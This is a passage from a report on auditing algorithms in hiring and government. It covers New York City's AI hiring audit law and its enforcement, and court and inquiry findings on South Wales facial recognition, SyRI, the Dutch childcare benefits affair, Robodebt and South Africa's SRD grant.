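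In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96 percent of ratios were above this limit, because each report contains many ratios (about 30 in the earlier reports). If each ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.80, about 70 percent of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer with a low ratio still complies.

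The audits also had more basic weaknesses.

| Weakness | How common it was | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits | The true ratio could be much higher or lower |
| Test data instead of records of real use | 16% of reports | The result may have little to do with actual hiring |
| No date of first use | 86% of audits | Readers cannot tell whether the tool was in use before its first audit |
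| No job or position named | 62% of audits | Applicants cannot tell whether the audit covers their job |
| A ratio above 1 | 54% of audits | The auditor did not use the group with the highest rate for comparison, as the law requires |

Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80, and the sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. Suppose all 25 are women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 125 women, or 32 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If it selected them all, it selected 65 of 125 women, or 52 percent, and the ratio rises to 1.04.

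Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group where the audit gave enough information. They found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.80 in the extreme scenario where all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28 percent.

In at least one audit, the applicants' scores in the test data came from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so the audit could not reveal anything about the tool.

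Audits of real applicants can mislead too. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few of its own applicants, or none. For tools that score people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group score above the median, but 12 percent of men and 8 percent of women are in the top tenth. The official ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, a woman is two-thirds as likely as a man to get an interview.

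### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mainly in response to complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which found that 75 percent of test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

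The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. These could help officials find out how much weight recruiters give a score, and so whether the law applies.

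For now, employers have a financial reason to stay silent. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to an August article in City & State (2026) on a later review by the Comptroller. A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. Agencies could be reporting more fully or using more AI, but the count doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list.

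### Do assessments change projects?

Critics of self-assessment argue that it turns into paperwork. Das and colleagues warn that registers could reduce accountability to "a performative compliance exercise". The FactSheets and the New York audits support this criticism in cases where nobody checks the documents. But a poor document doesn't prove that the work behind it was useless, because a team may fix a serious problem and then describe the fix vaguely.

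The most favourable evidence comes from the Eticas Foundation, the non-profit that audited VioGén. Between 2022 and 2026, it worked with Germany's development agency, GIZ, to assess 13 AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the project teams willingly shared their documents, data, code and models, and that in every system the assessors found problems the teams could act on. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the assessors recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities from it before any release, changes that cost much less early in a project than after launch.

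Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report how many of these recommendations the teams carried out, and they note that a team gained no certificate, funding or regulatory advantage by acting on them. Although their account comes from the organisation that did the assessments, it is good evidence that early assessments find problems. It is much weaker evidence that projects changed as a result.

Canada could produce better evidence with little extra work. Its departments have to publish the pre-launch version of the impact questionnaire, but not the one from the design phase. If they published both, researchers could count how often a department added a human review, changed its data or removed a feature between the two. Researchers would also need the design-phase version for projects that never launched, since an assessment may have its greatest effect when it persuades a department to stop.

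### Who chooses the auditor and who decides what to publish

The New York law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Three firms produced 56 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor stated whether tools "passed" its standards, even when race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be too lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not publish the audits.

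Gerchick and colleagues also mention the danger of "opinion shopping", in which a client tries several auditors and publishes the most favourable report. This can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool's true ratio is exactly at the limit of 0.80, so an audit of a random sample is about equally likely to find a ratio above or below it. A client that commissions three audits with separate samples then has about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one favourable result.

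Employers in the collection that published reports in both 2023 and 2024 almost always kept the same auditor. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders cannot see the reports that clients rejected.

Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews by Lara Groves and others in which auditors working under the New York law described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. Employers often rent their tools from vendors, so the employer paying for an audit may not control that data.

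In poorer countries, whether an audit happens often depends on a development bank or aid agency. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent evaluations of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and southern and south-eastern Asia. They found fewer than 20 published in ten years. Other researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

Two of Eticas's own audits show why publication matters. The first examined Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its high-risk predictions were correct for 68 percent of men but only 39 percent of women. It also underestimated the risk for younger women, so it could both raise false alarms about them and miss those in danger. The Inter-American Development Bank, which commissioned the audit, published it in 2021, so hospitals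 can use the results to decide when to consider more than the score.

The second audit covered a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk, which scored 3.9 million children. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard have since described the findings without naming the country. The developers had trained the model to predict whether the authorities would separate a child from the family, because they could predict this outcome best. Many children suffer serious harm without being separated, so the model could overlook them.

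The model's published performance figure was 0.94, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was separated above one who was not. Such a figure can look excellent even when most alerts are wrong. The authorities separated about 300 of every 100,000 children. The model raised alerts for the 5,000 with the highest scores, which caught 219 of the 300 (73 percent) and missed the other 81. Only about 4 percent of the alerts therefore concerned a child who was separated. A caseworker who knew only the 0.94 figure would probably trust the model far too much.

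Funding can also limit what an auditor examines. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell identified possible privacy and governance risks but did not measure them, because the funding conditions restricted the audit to bias and fairness. She disclosed this restriction. Every audit report should disclose such limits, since readers may otherwise assume that the auditor checked everything and found nothing else wrong.

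Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require independent evaluations and to write publication into the contract before anyone knows the results. Their foundation would probably gain work from this, but medicine offers a good precedent. In 2005, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. The paper cites a study of large, publicly funded cardiovascular trials, in which the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 percent before registration became mandatory to 8 percent afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed, but we would expect a fall if researchers had previously been free to choose which outcomes to report.

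A public body could register each audit in the same way, listing the auditor, the questions, the measures and a publication date. A regulator could choose the auditor from an approved list and set the fee, so that auditors would not lose future work by reporting bad results. Details that would help fraudsters, for example, might have to stay confidential, but the contract can define these exceptions in advance, since a ministry that has just received an alarming report has little reason to agree to publish it.

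## What courts and inquiries have uncovered

Courts and public inquiries can often obtain internal documents and sworn evidence that an agency would not have published. Five cases from the UK, the Netherlands, Australia and South Africa are especially useful to auditors. In each, a court or official investigation found that the government had broken the law, although the South African government has appealed. Most of the faults had little to do with model accuracy.

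### Live facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Cameras filmed people in public places, and software compared their faces with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the software reported a match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who believed the cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, took the force to court.

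In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the police on both data protection and equality, even though they had written an impact assessment for each. The court found that police policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The data protection assessment did not address these risks because it assumed that the police were respecting the right to private life. One police document allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police, but the data protection assessment left this category out. An auditor could have found the discrepancy by comparing the two documents.

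The equality duty requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might contribute to discrimination. The police had assessed this once, in April 2017, and had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The court ruled that the police had a duty to find out whether the software was biased, and it rejected several excuses for not doing so. It did not find that the software was in fact biased.

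The police relied on the officer who checked each match, but the judges noted that people also make mistakes when identifying strangers. The supplier said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but kept the details confidential. The court thought this secrecy might be commercially understandable, but the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier. The project's status as a trial did not help the police either, because a public body most needs this information during a trial.

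A police officer had also analysed 290 alerts and concluded that he saw no bias.

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Alerts for women were wrong 1.25 times as often as alerts for men. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because some of the wrong alerts for women involved two people whose faces were so generic that they matched many others. The judges identified a more basic problem, which was that the police deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert and so didn't know how many men and women had walked past. A woman walking past was about two-thirds as likely as a man to be wrongly flagged if equal numbers walked past, but 1.35 times as likely if there were twice as many men.

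Deleting the data protected people's privacy, so keeping it would have been a poor solution. The police could instead have tested the software on volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory later did. The expert witness for Bridges wanted to examine the training data, but a test on volunteers measures the errors directly and doesn't require the disclosure of trade secrets.

In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) welcomed the ruling's guidance on whether the government or the affected person should have to test for discrimination. Bridges won because the police had not checked for bias, which he could not have proved himself because even his expert had no access to the data.

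### SyRI and its secret model

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to link records from several agencies and search them for signs of benefit and tax fraud. The records could cover a person's work, taxes, property, housing and past penalties. If the system flagged someone as worth investigating, the ministry could send a risk report to the agencies involved. Nobody had to tell people that there was a report about them, though they could ask.

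The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. It found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". According to EPIC's *Dutch Court Rules Secret Welfare Algorithm Violates Human Rights* (2020), the court also saw a risk that the system would "inadvertently make connections based on bias".

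The court declined to order the state to disclose its risk models, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (2020), so the ruling reveals little about the models, including how often their risk reports were wrong. The case's main lesson for auditors is that secrecy can be a finding. An auditor who is refused access to a model should report that nobody outside the agency can verify it.

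According to the judgment, the government concentrated on particular neighbourhoods in 19 of 21 completed fraud-detection projects that used SyRI or its predecessors between 2008 and 2014. The minister said the projects were meant to improve living conditions there and to offer care to people who avoided it.

Using a model only in certain neighbourhoods can create a large disparity even if it treats everyone there alike. Suppose a city uses it in only one district, where it flags 2 percent of households, whatever their background. If half of the city's migrant households live in that district but only a tenth of its other households do, migrant households across the city are five times as likely as others to be flagged. An auditor could calculate this from a map and population statistics without seeing the model.

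### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a model to give childcare allowance applications a risk score, and officials examined the riskiest ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. An auditor could have discovered the use of nationality from the list of inputs.

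Both the way officials selected parents and the amounts they reclaimed caused harm. If parents could not account for a small part of their childcare costs, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not prove that they had paid a €500 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deeply into debt.

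Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court supported the strict reading of the law until October 2019. A low success rate on appeal was therefore not evidence that the tax authority was treating parents fairly. An auditor would have had to read the cases and check whether the repayments were proportionate to the mistakes.

In 2017 one of the tax authority's own legal advisers wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

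### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a simple averaging rule and no machine learning. The benefits agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not provide other evidence, the agency spread the tax figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

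Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the agency would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights and bill her A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

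The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to cabinet still indicated that no new law was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General confirmed the problem.

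Robodebt also removed the human checks that might have caught the errors. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Under the scheme, people had to explain the discrepancy online, sometimes with payslips several years old. Those who could not find their payslips, or never saw the letter, were likely to receive a debt based on averages.

From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department accepted the result in those cases but kept using the method on everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, others with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them.

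An auditor could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme early with very little technical work, by comparing a few dozen debts with people's payslips, reading the successful appeals and asking for the legal advice. By the time a court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

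The South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant during the pandemic in 2020. It pays R370 a month to adults who have less than R624 a month to live on. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, and an automated system has checked their income against government databases and bank records.

The bank check counts any money that enters an account. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money the applicant received on someone else's behalf. A person who borrows R700 to buy food can therefore lose the grant for having too much income.

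A think tank and a campaign group challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared many of them unconstitutional. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), ruled that applicants must also be able to apply at the agency's offices. He struck down both automated checks and limited "income" to money people receive regularly from work, business or investments. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them often enough. The government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, which the judge called "absurd".

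Applicants could appeal only online and could not submit new evidence. For example, someone whom a database wrongly listed as employed could not send in a dismissal letter. The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

Judge Twala accepted that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, and allowed the agency to keep asking applicants how they supported themselves. But he concluded that the government was using the automated checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He found no reasonable explanation for treating these applicants differently from people who apply for other grants. The judgment does not mention an impact assessment.

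The figures in the judgment show why auditors must also count people who do not apply. Between March and April 2022, when the new rules took effect, applications fell from about 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69 percent in both months, so an auditor who looked only at that rate would have missed the drop. The new rules also lowered the income limit, so the figures don't show how many people the online form itself deterred.

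Each month, between 10 and 15 percent of successful applicants did not receive their money. A test of the agency's decisions would have counted these people as correctly approved.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks were enough to help them. They reserved judgment and do not appear to have ruled by early December.

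### What a fairness ratio would have missed

Comparing error rates between groups would have helped in some of these cases, but it would have missed much of what went wrong.

| Case | What a comparison of groups might have shown | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| South Wales | More false alerts for women or minorities | Officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for, and where |
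| SyRI | Gaps within a screened neighbourhood | The government chose which neighbourhoods to screen |
| Childcare benefits | More checks on foreign nationals | A small mistake could cost a parent a whole year's allowance |
| Robodebt | More false debts in groups with irregular work | The law did not allow the calculation |
| South Africa | Higher refusal rates for some applicants | Some eligible people could not apply at all |

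An unlawful scheme like Robodebt could pass a test for discrimination. Removing nationality from the Dutch model would have ended one form of discrimination, but parents would still have had to repay far more than they owed.

All three benefit schemes left claimants to disprove the government's case, often with documents they no longer had or could not submit, and none gave them an appeal that reliably corrected the error. In the South Wales police case, by contrast, the court considered the effect on each passer-by negligible, and nobody was wrongly arrested on the two occasions it examined.

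Only the South African judge found that the government had designed its checks to exclude eligible people, and the appeal court may disagree. In the other four cases, the problem was usually that the government pursued a lawful aim, such as recovering overpayments or finding wanted people, by unlawful means.

### Auditing legality and redress

An auditor should begin by asking for all legal advice on the system, including drafts, and a record of how the agency responded. Legal advice is often confidential, so an outside auditor may not be allowed to read it. In that case, the auditor can ask the agency's chief lawyer to confirm in writing that the method is lawful and to name the provision that permits it. If the lawyer refuses, the auditor has good reason to investigate further.

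The auditor should then check whether the software uses the same definitions as the law. For the South African grant, three invented applicants would be enough, each with a single deposit of R700. One deposit is a regular wage, one is a loan, and one is money for a relative. Under Twala's reading of the law, only the first is income. If the system rejects all three applicants, its definition of income differs from the law's.

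An auditor assessing redress has to find out how many errors the appeals process corrects. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10 percent of them appeal, and half of those appeals succeed. The agency can report a 50 percent success rate for these appeals, but it has corrected only 50 of its 1,000 errors. If 1 percent of the appeals succeeded, it would have corrected only one error.

A low success rate for appeals can mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeal process fails to correct bad ones. Roberts (2026) reports that the groups challenging the South African rules told the appeal court that the grant system rejected 99 percent of appeals. That rate would be unsurprising even if many refusals were wrong, because the appeal relies on the information in the original application. To find out which explanation is right, an auditor could take 200 rejected appeals,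 ask the applicants for their missing documents and have independent reviewers decide the cases again.

The auditor should check whether an agency that lost a case then corrected the same error in everyone else's case or challenged the ruling in a higher court. Robodebt continued for more than two years after the first tribunal rulings because the department did neither.

### The limits of case reports

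Cases like these reach a court or an inquiry when somebody who believes a system has failed has the money or support to pursue it, so they cannot show what share of government systems are unlawful. If a country has 300 systems and its courts rule three unlawful, the true number could be three or 200. Systems that work well rarely lead to a judgment, so the cases also provide little evidence about which safeguards succeed.

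Evidence from courts and inquiries also arrives late. South Wales Police had been using facial recognition for more than three years when the Court of Appeal ruled against the force. The Royal Commission on Robodebt reported almost nine years after the first legal warning. In South Africa, applicants are still waiting to learn whether the online-only rule is lawful, more than four years after it took effect.

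Few cases establish how common a harm was. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the groups that brought the South African case, supported it with statements from 79 applicants. These are good evidence that the system made serious mistakes, but a sample of 79 people found by campaigners can't establish an error rate for millions. The groups also cited an estimate that the database checks wrongly rejected 35 percent of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. That estimate dates from October 2021, before the government introduced the rules at issue, and relies on assumptions about how often people change jobs. Robodebt is an exception, because the government had a record of every debt and could count them once it accepted that the method was unlawful.

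Judges also decide only the questions the parties raise. In the South Wales case, the UK's data protection regulator complained that the police's data protection assessment had ignored possible racial and gender bias. The judges did not decide whether this made the assessment unlawful, because the complaint fell outside the ground of appeal. Another police force therefore could not cite the ruling as proof that such an assessment may leave out bias.
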